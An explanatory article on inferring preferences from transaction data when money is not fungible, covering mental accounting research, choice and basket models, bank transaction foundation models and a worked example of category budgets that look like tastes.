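# Inferring preferences from spending and transaction data when money is not fungible

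## Fungible money, mental accounts and the three ways to read them

Economists, retailers, banks and makers of budgeting software try to infer what people want from receipts, card transactions, bank statements and household budgets. Most of the economic models behind this work assume that a person has one pot of money and spends each part of it wherever it does the most good. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and economists have gathered evidence that people often handle money differently. They set aside some for rent and some for fun, spend a refund more freely than a wage, and decide about tonight's dinner without considering next month's insurance. A model that leaves out these habits may fit the data well and still lead its users to wrong conclusions about the person.

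In an invented spending record, a woman brings home $3,000 a month. Every month for a year, she eats out about ten times between the 1st and the 20th, spending $300 in total. After the 20th she does not eat out at all. She has not run out of money, since her balance on the 20th is never below $800 and she keeps buying clothes, books and petrol for the rest of the month.

Perhaps she has had enough of restaurants by then and likes to cook. Perhaps she limits herself to $300 a month for restaurants, although she would love to go out again. Or perhaps she wrongly believes she cannot afford another dinner, because she tracks her restaurant spending and never looks at the $800. So the same twelve months of transactions could come from a taste, a self-imposed limit or an error.

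Stropoli's *Chicago Booth Review* article *Your Spending Habits Are All in Your Head* describes a family meal that cost Daniel Bartels $90 when he had expected $50 or $60. His first thought was that the family would have to skip its usual Friday takeaway. Bartels, who studies such decisions at the University of Chicago's business school, then noticed that he had not considered spending less on clothes or gifts instead. His bank statement would show a missing takeaway but not the reason for it, which is public only because he gave it.

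### One purse or several

*Fungibility* is the principle that any unit of money can replace any other, so its source and label should not affect what someone buys. For example, $20 from a birthday and $20 from a part-time job will buy the same groceries (St. Louis Fed, *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices*, 2026).

A *mental account* is a sum that a person treats as reserved for one category, source or period, although no outside rule enforces this. If the woman thinks of her $300 as restaurant money, it is a mental account, and also a *category budget* because it is defined by a kind of spending. A *label* is a name or stated purpose on money that does not legally restrict its use, such as "for books" on an aunt's cheque. *Narrow bracketing* means deciding one choice or period at a time without considering its effect on the others. For example, a person brackets narrowly if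 they consider only whether each $12 lunch is worth $12, and not how twenty such lunches would affect their summer holiday. A person can do this without having any mental accounts.

The standard theory has no place for any of this. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, sets it out before proposing a replacement. A consumer with income I faces prices p₁ to pₙ and picks quantities z₁ to zₙ so as to

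maximise U(z₁, …, zₙ) subject to p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ ≤ I.

U is the utility function, a summary of how much the person values each possible bundle of goods. At the best bundle, every good that the person buys in adjustable amounts satisfies

(∂U/∂zᵢ) / pᵢ = λ.

The left side is the extra utility from one more dollar spent on good i. The right side, λ, is the *marginal utility of money*, the value to the person of one more dollar. There is one budget, so there is one λ. If the last dollar the woman spends on restaurants gives her more utility than the last dollar she spends on clothes, she gains by moving money from clothes to restaurants until the two are equal. A *single-purse model* is any model that assumes one budget with one λ. In such a model, the only explanation for her not eating out after the 20th is that a late-month dinner is worth less to her than its price times λ.

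Economists infer tastes from choices through *revealed preference*, the inference that a chosen bundle is at least as good, for the chooser, as every other bundle she could afford. If she could afford a $30 dinner on the 21st and cooked instead, then cooking and keeping the $30 for other things was at least as good for her as the dinner. This inference depends on what counts as affordable. With $800 in the bank, she could pay for the dinner. But if she limits herself to her restaurant money and has already spent it, the dinner was not among her options, and we can't infer how much she wanted it from the fact that she didn't buy it.

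### The lost ticket

The best-known evidence that people keep separate mental accounts is a question about theatre tickets, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). In the version that Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report, 200 people imagined that they had paid $10 for a ticket to a play and discovered at the door that they had lost it. Only 46% said they would pay $10 for another. A separate group of 183 imagined arriving without a ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 bill, and 88% said they would still buy a ticket.

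Both groups are $10 poorer and face the same choice, so in a single-purse model their answers should match. Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference with what they call topical accounts. People charge the lost ticket to the account for the play, so a second ticket brings the cost of the evening to $20, which many find too much. They do not charge the lost bill to that account, and losing it only makes them feel slightly less well off.

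The economist Thaler turned observations like these into a theory of the consumer. His 1985 paper opens with two couples whose airline lost the salmon they had caught on holiday and paid them $300. They spent $225 of it on one restaurant dinner, more than they had ever spent on a meal out. "Money is not supposed to have labels attached to it", Thaler comments, yet the couples treated the $300 as both a windfall and food money. Thaler argues that a raise of $150 a year for each couple would not have led to that dinner, even though it would have been worth more.

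His model replaces the single λ with a separate hurdle, k, for each category and period. The consumer buys a good if its value per dollar, including any pleasure in getting a good deal, is greater than k. If people optimised over all their money at once, every k would be equal and the budgeting would make no difference. In the invented record, the hurdle for restaurants would rise on the 20th while the hurdle for clothes stayed the same. Thaler notes that families who sort their pay into envelopes follow the model openly, and that most others follow it more loosely. The habit seems common among people who budget. Stropoli cites research in which over 90% of those with a household budget tracked their spending by category.

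Much of the recent replication work starts from Thaler's 1999 review, *Mental Accounting Matters*. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman gave 17 problems from the review to about a thousand Americans online, each of whom answered roughly half of them. Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, reports that the final results supported 11 problems, were mixed for 3 and did not support the other 3. A larger, later project, *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, found stronger support. Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026) tested 5,589 people and replicated 133 of 147 effects when they analysed each separately, though the effects may be weaker in poorer countries.

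The lost-ticket effect still replicates, but the gap between losing a ticket and losing cash has shrunk. Li and Feldman found that 77% would buy a ticket after losing the first one and 90% after losing the same amount in cash. Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, kept the original $10 price and got 65% and 80%. When they raised the price to €40 to allow for four decades of inflation and asked the same people both questions, the figures were 36% and 69%. People do keep separate mental accounts, but at $10 most people in the recent samples would still have bought the second ticket, so a system that assumed a strict theatre account for every customer would be wrong about most of them.

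Kahneman and Tversky found that 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so when the calculator cost $125. In one of the weaker replications, Li and Feldman got 11% and 7%. They suggest that the drive may now cost more than the $5 it saves. If so, this ordinary expense could be hiding the effect of mental accounting. All of these results come from answers to imagined situations. They make it plausible that separate accounts lie behind real spending records, but they don't show how often.

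### Preference, constraint or bias

Even if the woman does keep a restaurant account, there are three ways to read it, and a system that works from her record should act differently under each.

The preference reading puts the account in the utility function. Her options are everything she can pay for, and U depends on both the goods and what she has already spent on restaurants this month, so the eleventh dinner is worth less to her. Kahneman and Tversky allow for this, noting that paying twice for one ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash. If such feelings count as legitimate consequences, people who answer the two questions differently have not made a mistake. A system that adopts this reading should take the record at face value, stop suggesting restaurants on the 20th, and not assume that she is missing anything.

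A constraint belongs in the set of permitted options. Here U is the ordinary one, and she would enjoy a dinner on the 21st as much as she enjoyed the one on the 19th, but she chooses under two limits:

total spending ≤ I, and restaurant spending ≤ $300.

Thaler leans toward this reading when he describes mental accounting as part of how people solve their self-control problems. On this reading, the system should keep its high estimate of how much she likes restaurants and work within the limit. It could help her spread the $300 over the month or look for cheaper places. It should also expect her to welcome a restaurant voucher on the 25th, whereas on the preference reading she might well not.

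On the error reading, a person's choice is biased if it differs from what she would endorse after looking at all her money and the whole month together. If her late-month cooking is biased in this sense, the system should stop treating it as evidence of her tastes, and it has a reason to show her the $800. If she then books a table and doesn't regret it afterwards, that gives the error reading a good deal of support.

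The transactions don't show e, but people's responses to both versions of a problem give some hint of it. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who had already answered the lost-cash question were more willing to replace a lost ticket, while answering the ticket question first did not affect answers to the cash question. They concluded that the comparison helped people see the lost ticket as lost cash, which looks like the correction of an error. But of the 270 people to whom Miccoli and Reips put both questions, 186 would buy a ticket after losing the cash and 98 after losing the ticket, so at least 88 answered the two differently. Some of them saw the ticket question first and may not have had the comparison in mind. Others seem to have considered both losses and still thought them different.

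The three readings can also overlap. "Preference" and "constraint" describe where the account enters her decision, while "bias" concerns whether she would stand by the result. A limit can therefore be both a constraint and a mistake. Suppose she set the $300 limit years ago, when she earned half her present salary, and has not thought about it since. She follows it faithfully but might drop it if someone asked her about it.

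### Predicting the purchase and knowing what is good for the buyer

A model trained on the woman's first twelve months will predict no restaurant spending after the 20th of the thirteenth month. If her habits last, that prediction will be correct under all three readings, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model has identified her preferences. A model that adjusted for her supposed error and forecast a dinner on the 21st would be less accurate on the same test, even if she would have enjoyed the dinner.

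Kahneman and Tversky distinguish decision value from experience value. *Decision value* is what an anticipated outcome contributes to an option's appeal when someone chooses. *Experience value* is the pleasure or pain of the outcome when it arrives. Decision theory usually tacitly assumes that the two coincide. Purchases are evidence about decision value, but they are evidence about experience value only to the extent that this assumption holds.

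Spending can make a preference look stronger or weaker than it is. Kahneman and Tversky cite Thaler's example of a man who pays a tennis club's membership fee, develops tennis elbow, and keeps playing in agony to avoid wasting the money. A model could forecast his visits well, but it would be wrong to infer from them that he enjoys playing. (He may not be typical, since 76% of the people Li and Feldman asked said they would stop.) Thaler also describes Mr. S, who admires a $125 cashmere sweater but doesn't buy it because he thinks it is too extravagant. Later that month his wife gives him the same sweater for his birthday and he is very happy, even though the couple have only joint bank accounts. His purchases would support the correct forecast that he doesn't buy cashmere, but it would be wrong to infer from them that he doesn't want it.

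How much this matters depends on what the data is used for. A restaurant deciding how many tables to staff on the 25th needs the forecast but not her reasons. An assistant with permission to spend her money needs to know whether she would be glad of the dinner.

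## How models turn purchases and payments into preferences

The same model could produce both the restaurant's forecast and the assistant's judgement, so it matters where assumptions about money are made. Economists' choice models include λ explicitly. Algorithms that learn a utility function from prices and baskets assume a single budget. The neural networks that banks and card companies now train on payment histories have neither a λ nor a budget, and people make the assumption later, when they use the output to recommend or advise.

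### Tastes, prices and willingness to pay

A *discrete-choice model* explains why a person picks one option out of several, such as one restaurant out of six. The analyst needs to know which options she had, what each was like, what each cost and which one she chose. The standard model gives option j the utility

Uⱼ = β·xⱼ − λpⱼ + εⱼ.

Here xⱼ lists the option's attributes (a terrace, a short walk), β holds her taste for each attribute, pⱼ is the price, and εⱼ is noise, meaning whatever swayed her that the analyst can't see. She picks the option with the highest utility. In the *logit* version, the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the probability that she picks option j is

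exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ),

where V is the utility without the noise. Software searches for the β and λ that make her actual choices most probable.

Suppose a terrace adds β to her utility and each extra dollar on the bill subtracts λ. A terrace surcharge of s dollars leaves her indifferent when β − λs = 0, so the most she will pay for the terrace is s = β/λ, her *willingness to pay*. If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, this is $10.

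Suppose a terrace table gives a diner 0.5 units of utility, and λ, the utility of an extra dollar, is 0.05 in her restaurant account. She would pay up to $10 extra for the terrace. Suppose she also keeps a separate account for clothes, which rarely runs short, so λ there is only 0.025. Something that gives her the same 0.5 units is then worth $20 to her in a clothes shop. A developer who used the λ from her clothes purchases would expect her to accept a $15 surcharge for the terrace. When she refuses, the developer may conclude that she doesn't care much for terraces. Willingness to pay in one category predicts willingness to pay in another only if both have the same λ, as they would if she kept all her money in one account.

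Fitting one model to restaurants and another to clothes, then comparing their price coefficients, can't establish whether a dollar is worth the same to her in both categories, because choices reveal utility only relative to the noise. If β, λ and ε all double, she makes the same choices as before, so the software has to fix the size of the noise arbitrarily, and it uses the same size in both models. If the noise in her clothes choices is twice as large as in her restaurant choices, the estimated price coefficient for clothes will be half as large even when a dollar is worth the same to her in both. Her willingness to pay within each category can still be estimated, because the size of the noise cancels out of β/λ.

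Grocery baskets are harder to model because a shopper buys many items on one trip and some of them go together. *SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) models a customer who fills her basket one item at a time. At each step, an item's utility is the sum of its general popularity, the match between her tastes and the item's attributes, a seasonal effect, its fit with what is already in the basket, a price term and Gumbel noise. The trip ends when "checkout" has the highest utility. The model learns both tastes and attributes from the baskets, which cover nearly six thousand items from a grocery chain.

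The model can also account for shoppers thinking one item ahead. In a simulation where taco shells were expensive, the version without this feature gave taco seasoning a 17% chance of being a new parent's first pick. The version with it gave 6%, since seasoning is of little use without shells. On the real data, Ruiz and colleagues report better predictions than the leading alternatives, including for baskets bought at unusual prices. Predicting those baskets is a more demanding test than forecasting an ordinary week, and success on it makes the model credible for questions such as how sales of shells would change if their price rose.

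SHOPPER is not strictly a single-purse model, because it does not require a dollar to have the same value across items. Its price term is −τ·log(price ÷ usual price), with a separate sensitivity τ for each combination of customer and item, so the loss of utility from one more dollar is τ divided by the price. For two items with the same τ, one at $2 and the other at $40, the implied value of a dollar differs by a factor of twenty. A common λ would require τ to rise in proportion to an item's usual price, which the model does not impose. SHOPPER also has no budget. The next item's utility depends on what is in the basket, not on how much the shopper has spent this month, so the model treats a shopper who stops at $100 because her grocery money has run out the same as one who has everything she came for.

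Payment companies today often build recommenders without a price term. *SAGA* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at PayPal that learns from checkouts, transfers between people, app use and emails. It reduces each event to six attributes, such as the product and the merchant's category, and learns to predict the next event. When PayPal added the result to an existing ranking system in a live experiment, clicks rose by 5.05% in one part of the app and did not change significantly in another. SAGA can rank products by how likely a customer is to respond to them, but it has no price coefficient by which to divide the strength of a taste, so it does not estimate what the customer would give up to have them.

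Adding payment data did not always improve the model's rankings. In offline tests, a version of the model trained only on app and message activity improved click rankings by 3.1% in one part of the app. Adding payments lowered the gain to 2.5%, and only the full set of data raised it to 6.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that rare, strong signals such as payments mix badly with frequent, weak ones until the data become more varied.

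### Learning a utility function from baskets

Computer scientists have asked how many purchases an algorithm must observe before it can recover the buyer's utility function. In Zadimoghaddam and Roth's *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012), a rational buyer faces randomly drawn prices and a randomly drawn budget each day, and buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford. An observer, who might be a seller hoping to "optimally exploit" her behaviour, tries to predict her next basket.

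*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier result by Beigman and Vohra. If the observer assumes only that more is better and that extra units add less and less utility, no finite number of purchases is enough to predict future ones reliably. Some utility function with these properties will always fit the past purchases, but it may still predict later ones badly. Assuming a simpler shape for the utility function avoids this problem.

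The simplest utility function is linear, U(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, where aⱼ is the value of one whole unit of good j and the buyer can take any fraction of it. She does best by ranking the goods by value per dollar, aⱼ/pⱼ, and buying down the list until the money runs out. For this case, Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows in proportion to d/ε, where d is the number of goods and ε is the share of future cases in which the predicted basket may be worse than the best one. The proof comes with an efficient algorithm.

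In every observation, the algorithm receives the prices, the total budget B and the basket. The guarantee assumes that the buyer maximised one utility function under one limit, p·x ≤ B, which treats all the money as a single purse. It also assumes that future prices and budgets come from the same distribution as past ones. The point on the list where the money runs out sets λ, which is the same for all goods.

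A second spending limit can lead an algorithm to infer the wrong preference. For example, a dinner is worth 0.6 to a buyer and a book 0.4. Each costs $20, and she has $30. If that is her only limit, she buys the whole dinner and half the book (a shared copy, say). But if she also allows herself only $10 for restaurants, she buys half the dinner and the whole book. An algorithm given only the prices, the $30 and the basket must infer that she values the book at least as much as the dinner, although she values it less.

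Balcan and colleagues extend their results to buyers whose choices fit a linear utility function only most of the time. This helps with occasional lapses, but not with a restaurant limit that takes effect on the 20th of every month, because the limit shifts choices in the same direction each time. They also show that an observer who can choose the prices and budgets can recover a linear utility function exactly. Shops can experiment with prices, but they can't control what a customer regards as her budget, and transaction data rarely record it. Analysts usually substitute total spending for B, and that total doesn't show the $10 limit.

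### Models trained on payment histories

Since 2025, several financial companies have published *foundation models* of transactions, which are large networks trained once on many records and then adapted to many tasks. Most are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes Nubank's nuFormer, *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes Visa's model, and *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes Revolut's. Trustly, a company that connects to people's bank accounts, trained a similar network on accounts from about 10,000 North American institutions (Polleti, Santana and Fontes, 2025, *Open Banking Foundational Model*).

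A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary, so the first step is to turn payments into tokens. In nuFormer, a $30 dinner on Friday 19 June becomes one token for "money out", one for the amount (as one of 21 brackets), one each for the month, the day and the weekday, and a few for pieces of the text description. This takes about a quarter as many tokens as writing the payment as ordinary text. The text version would take about 55 tokens, so only 37 payments would fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens. PRAGMA attaches a field name and a time to every value, so that the network can distinguish an amount in euros from a number in a description.

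Training needs no labels. nuFormer reads the history from left to right and learns to predict the next token. TREASURE predicts the attributes of the next card payment, including the merchant and a probability curve for the amount. PRAGMA and the Open Banking model use *masked training*, in which the software hides part of the history and the network fills it in using what comes before and after. Each network adjusts millions of internal numbers until its predictions stop improving. It also produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the customer's history, which a smaller model can use for a specific task such as predicting default.

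| Model | What one history contains | Training task | Self-reported result against a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer (Braithwaite and colleagues) | One customer's transactions in three Nubank products | Predict the next token | Default prediction up 1.25% |
| TREASURE (Yeh and colleagues) | Up to 512 payments on one card | Predict the next payment | Detection of abnormal behaviour up 111%, merchant recommendation up 104% |
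| PRAGMA (Ostroukhov and colleagues) | One Revolut user's payments, app use, trading and messages | Fill in hidden tokens | Default prediction up 12.4% or 130.2%, depending on the measure |
| Open Banking model (Polleti and colleagues) | Up to 90 days of one bank account | Fill in hidden tokens | Ahead of older methods on most of 19 tasks |

These percentages are not comparable. Nubank's 1.25% and Revolut's 12.4% are both improvements in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, but each company measured against its own earlier system. Revolut's 130.2% is an improvement in a score that focuses on the rare defaulters, where a low starting score makes large relative gains easy. Visa's 111% uses a secret in-house measure. The Open Banking scores show only how four methods rank on each task, with the best at 1 and the worst at 0, so even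 a method that scores 1 may predict poorly. Outsiders cannot check any of these results because the data are private.

Nubank's figure is the smallest and probably the most informative. It comes from a system that the bank uses for over 100 million customers, and Braithwaite and colleagues also tested the system's components separately. On a smaller dataset, analysts' hand-designed summaries and credit-bureau scores, used without the transformer, performed 0.96% worse than the full model. The transformer alone performed 2.83% worse. The raw sequence of payments adds to what banks already knew about their customers but does not replace it.

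None of the models contains a utility function, and most of what they predict has little to do with what the customer wants. PRAGMA's "lifetime value" is the probability that a user will bring Revolut a profit. Its other tasks include predicting fraud, default and whether someone will open a message about an unfinished credit application. TREASURE's forecast of the next merchant comes closest to capturing taste, and its first guess is right 14% of the time (43% for the merchant's category). A payment combines price and quantity and leaves out the options the customer turned down, so nobody could estimate λ from these histories alone, however long they were.

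The networks therefore don't depend on money being fungible or non-fungible, and they could learn the invented woman's restaurant habit, since nuFormer has a token for the day of the month. But the network's output doesn't justify treating the predicted probability of eating out as a measure of liking, as a marketing team does when it sends restaurant offers only to people with a high probability. Nor does it justify treating a restaurant dollar and a holiday dollar as interchangeable for her, as a budgeting tool or a chat assistant linked to her bank account would if it suggested that she eat out less and put $60 towards a holiday.

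Models can also infer a little about the payer from payment histories. The Open Banking tasks include predicting an account holder's age and gender. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) predicted people's Big Five personality scores from their bank records. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at r = .15, which means they explained about 2% of the variation between people. That might help someone advertising to millions, but it is close to useless for working out what a particular customer would like.

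### Purchases that the record leaves out

Transaction records are almost never complete, though everything so far has assumed they are. A shop's records cover only its own goods, and a TREASURE history covers one card. Suppose the woman takes out a second card that pays cash back on groceries and moves her $400 a month of food shopping to it. Her grocery spending on the first card falls to zero. A model that treats spending on the first card as her whole demand would infer that she has lost interest in food or run into financial trouble, even though her total spending has not changed.

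Mental accounting can make this worse. If someone uses one card for the household and another for fun, a model that treats each card as a separate person will infer two people with very different tastes. Bank account data help only partly. Polleti and colleagues cover thousands of institutions but still treat every account number as a separate history, and the window of transactions they use usually holds fewer than 20. Their transformers were also the weakest of the four methods at estimating income and balance, the two things one would most like to know about a budget.

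*CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) offers a partial remedy for small businesses. It predicts when each of a firm's customers and suppliers will next exchange money with the firm, using data that include which of up to eight accounts each payment went through. The model can therefore recognize a regular payment that alternates between two accounts, which the lender's older method treated as noise. It also estimates the probability that a stream of payments has stopped for good. But it can track payments only across accounts visible to the lender.

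Economists usually handle missing goods, a separate problem from missing payments, by assuming *weak separability*, which means that a shopper's ranking of grocery baskets does not depend on what else she buys. She then picks the best basket for whatever total she spends on groceries, so an analyst can test the grocery data alone with GARP, the usual check for consistent choices. This works even if the total comes from a mental account. However, the method can't compare situations in which prices differ, because it takes the total as given and ignores what else the money could have bought.

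*Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for partial baskets that accounts for other uses of money. Its example is a shopper who buys only fresh produce and pizza. On the first trip, each costs $1 a unit, and she buys 3 units of produce and 1 of pizza for $4. On the second trip, produce costs $2 and pizza still costs $1, and she buys 1 unit of produce and 4 of pizza for $6. Ordinary revealed preference can't rank the two baskets because each would have cost more than she spent on the other trip. The second basket would have cost $5 on the first trip, when she spent $4, and the first would have cost $7 on the second trip, when she spent $6.

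The prices can still be ranked. She is better off with the first trip's prices, because at those prices she could have bought her second basket for $5 instead of $6 and kept a dollar for something else. In general, she reveals a preference for prices p over prices p′ if the basket she chose at p′ would have cost less at p. Deb and colleagues' *generalised axiom of price preference*, or GAPP, requires that these preferences never form a cycle. They prove that a set of purchases satisfies GAPP exactly when a single function U(x, −e) can explain every purchase, where x is the basket and e is what it cost. In this model, the shopper likes goods, dislikes spending and has no fixed grocery budget.

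In the closely related logit formula, the dislike of spending is λe, where e is the amount spent, so the shopper minds every dollar equally. The more general model allows the shopper to mind spending the tenth dollar in the supermarket more than the first. One can derive this model from a standard consumer who divides a fixed total between groceries and everything else, provided that the price of everything else stays constant. Deb and colleagues also accept a looser interpretation, in which the shopper estimates what a dollar is worth elsewhere using a rule of thumb that may not be quite optimal.

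They tested a version for whole populations on household spending surveys from Canada and the United Kingdom and found support for it. For a given change in prices, they could usually determine the share of households that became better or worse off to within ten percentage points, even though the data covered only part of what people buy. The method requires the shopper's trade-off between goods and money to stay stable, so a large inheritance or a jump in rents during the period could invalidate it. It also needs prices and quantities, which a supermarket has but a card network does not. It doesn't help with the second card, because it allows for goods outside the data but not for groceries the shopper bought that the analyst missed.

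The GAPP test also can't show whether a shopper weighs groceries against everything else. Suppose she spends exactly $100 on groceries each week, whatever the prices, because that is her grocery account. Since her total never changes, she can afford last week's basket this week exactly when it costs no more than it did last week. GAPP and GARP then coincide, and she passes both as long as she chooses sensibly within her $100. An analyst could correctly conclude that lower food prices make her better off without knowing whether she would rather have had $90 of groceries and $10 towards her rent.

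## Category budgets that look like tastes

A category budget like the shopper's $100 for groceries causes a more serious error when an analyst uses spending to estimate how much someone values the category. A person with a budget can buy exactly what someone with a weaker taste for the category would buy without one. A single-purse model then fits the purchases perfectly but underestimates the person's taste.

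### A household that limits itself to $200

An invented household has $1,000 a month. It spends r dollars on restaurants and e dollars on everything else, and its utility is

U = 0.3 ln(r) + 0.7 ln(e).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar in a category adds less utility than the one before. An extra restaurant dollar adds 0.3/r, and an extra dollar elsewhere adds 0.7/e. With a single purse, the household would shift money until these were equal, at $300 for restaurants and $700 for everything else, where the last dollar adds 0.001 in both. Economists call this utility function *Cobb-Douglas*. Someone who maximises it spends a fixed share of income on each category, equal to that category's weight (here 30% and 70%).

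But the household has decided to spend only $200 a month on restaurants, which leaves $800 for the rest. An analyst who fits a single-purse Cobb-Douglas model will take the restaurant weight from the spending share and get 0.2. The fit looks fine because, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the last dollar adds the same utility in restaurants (0.2/200) as elsewhere (0.8/800), which is 0.001. The model has a single λ only because the analyst has underestimated the household's taste for restaurants by a third.

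The true weights give a different picture:

- restaurants: 0.3/200 = 0.0015 per dollar
- everything else: 0.7/800 = 0.000875 per dollar

No single λ can equal both numbers. Each is the *shadow price* of its account, the gain from raising that account's limit by one dollar. An extra dollar in the restaurant account is worth about 1.7 times as much to the household as one in the other account, so the household would gain by moving money into the restaurant account if it were willing to.

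The error matters once someone acts on the estimate. Suppose the household gets a $100 monthly raise and asks a budgeting app how to divide it. An app that uses the fitted weights will suggest $20 for restaurants and $80 for everything else. With the true weights, the whole $100 should go to restaurants, because even the 300th restaurant dollar adds 0.001, more than the 0.000875 added by another dollar spent on everything else.

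The household may hardly notice the limit. Without it, the household could reach its present level of utility on about $972 a month, so the limit costs it roughly $28 a month, before counting any benefit such as help with self-control. Even so, the limit can make the estimated taste wrong by a third.

### Why price changes do not reveal the budget

An analyst might hope to find the budget by watching what happens when restaurant prices change. If a meal costs p dollars and the household always spends its budget b, it buys

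q = b/p

meals. A Cobb-Douglas consumer with no budget, a restaurant weight of a and an income of m spends am dollars on restaurants whatever the price, and so buys

q = am/p.

When am = b, the two formulas are the same. If income stays at $1,000, a household with a fixed $200 restaurant budget will buy the same number of meals at every price as a household with no budget and a restaurant weight of 0.2.

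| Monthly income | Price of a meal | Fixed $200 budget | No budget, weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | 10 meals ($200) | 10 meals ($200) |
| $1,000 | $25 | 8 meals ($200) | 8 meals ($200) |
| $1,200 | $20 | 10 meals ($200) | 12 meals ($240) |

Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026) state this formally in Proposition 3(ii) of *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting*, where they also argue that fixed budgets protect buyers from sellers' markups. The proposition compares a "rigid mental accountant" with a consumer who redivides her income between categories whenever prices change. How she divides it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily she replaces one category with another when relative prices change. If σ = 1, she is the Cobb-Douglas consumer, and we can't distinguish her from the mental accountant by observing how they respond to price changes at a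 constant income.

In the other two parts of the proposition, a consumer without a category budget spends differently from one with a fixed budget. When a category's price rises, she spends less on it if σ is above 1 and more if σ is below 1. Suppose two such consumers each spend $200 of their $1,000 on restaurants when a meal costs $20. If the price rises to $25, a household with a fixed $200 restaurant budget still spends $200, but the consumer with σ = 2 cuts her restaurant spending to about $167 and the one with σ = 0.5 raises hers to about $218.

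So the budget can hide a second taste, the household's willingness to swap restaurant meals for other things. As long as the household keeps spending the full $200, the analyst will infer from its purchases that σ = 1, whatever that willingness is. A restaurant that used this estimate to predict what its customers would do without their budgets could get even the direction of the change in spending wrong.

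A change in income can separate the two explanations. If the household's monthly income rises to $1,200, a constant share of 20% predicts $240 of restaurant spending, while the fixed budget predicts $200. If income falls to $600, the constant share predicts $120, while the budget explanation predicts $180, because the household would want to spend less than its $200 limit.

This works only until the household revises its budget. If it sets the budget at 20% of income every month, the difference disappears. Pretnar, Montgomery and Olivola (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Mental Accounting*, faced this problem in preliminary work on weekly-paid customers of a large American bank who used prepaid debit cards. Their model assumes that people have separate budgets for restaurants, petrol, groceries and everything else, and estimates how often people change them. Customers who change every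 budget in every period look the same as people with no mental accounts. Pretnar and colleagues conclude that most people revise infrequently, although their median estimate is about one budget change a week, which is fairly often for someone with four budgets. They had to infer the budgets from the spending, so the estimate depends heavily on their model.

### Petrol grades and the price of oil

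The best-known field test of fungibility uses petrol, which American stations sell in regular, midgrade and premium. Premium costs more, and most of the cars that run on it don't need it. When the price of oil rises, all three grades go up by about the same amount, so the driver is poorer but the extra cost of premium barely changes. A typical household bought 1,183 gallons a year, so an increase of $1 a gallon cost it about as much as losing $1,200 of income. If money is fungible, the household should respond to both losses the same way.

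In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) tested whether households treat money as fungible, using 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 households at an American grocery chain between 2006 and early 2009. Their logit model lets λ rise by different amounts when a household's petrol spending rises by $1,000 and when its total spending falls by $1,000. Fungibility requires the two amounts to be equal.

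A $1 increase in the petrol price raised the share of petrol purchases that were regular grade by 1.4 percentage points. A $1,000 change in petrol costs moved that share by 1.2 points, while a $1,000 change in total spending moved it by only 0.08. Across the main versions of the model, households responded 15 to 33 times as strongly to money lost to higher petrol prices as to the same amount lost elsewhere.

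The result is especially hard to explain by income in the second half of 2008. The financial crisis was making households poorer, which should have pushed them towards regular. But petrol prices were also falling, and the share of regular dropped by almost 4 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the same households changing grades, rather than from a change in who was buying petrol.

Drivers bought less premium in early 2008, when petrol rose from $2.98 to $4.10. The later reversal and a comparison with other goods both count against a loss of taste for premium, which an analyst with data only from those months might have inferred. Poorer households in the data bought cheaper brands of milk and orange juice, but expensive petrol did not push households towards those brands, even though they chose petrol as if they had become much poorer.

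This is strong evidence against a single λ, but it doesn't show that households had a fixed petrol budget. Few purchases changed grade, and the grades were only about 10 cents apart, so switching offset just 0.2 cents of each dollar increase in the price. Hastings and Shapiro conclude that any category budgets "must be flexible". In their own budgeting model, a household can spend more or less than usual on a purchase of petrol but dislikes doing so, and the dislike grows with the square of the difference. This model fitted better than models based on disappointed expectations or on how much prices stand out, but both of those could match the data almost perfectly with somewhat looser assumptions.

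The pattern did not hold for every household either. Hastings and Shapiro's *Online Appendix* (2013) reports that 59% of households bought regular petrol more often when petrol was expensive. The other 41% showed no relationship or the opposite one.

Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues used the transactions of a large panel of people to study the sharp fall in petrol prices in 2014 in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices* (2023). They estimate that people spend roughly one dollar of every dollar gained from a lasting, unexpected rise in income. This suggests that people spent their petrol savings on other things, which they would not have done if they had reserved the money for petrol. The two findings are compatible if drivers compare each fill-up with what they usually pay but don't set aside a fixed sum for petrol.

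### Cutting back after a purchase

A budget can also look like a taste within a single month. If someone buys a shirt and then spends less on clothes for the next few weeks, she may have enough clothes, or she may be counting the shirt against her clothing budget. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, argue from three studies that people do count purchases this way and sometimes buy less than they would like as a result. Purchases reduced later spending in the same category, especially if they were typical of it, as a shirt is more typical of clothing than gloves are. Heath and Soll take this as a sign of budget tracking, since people are more likely to count a typical purchase against the budget. But satisfied wants could also explain the pattern, because a new shirt may reduce the need for another garment more than new gloves do.

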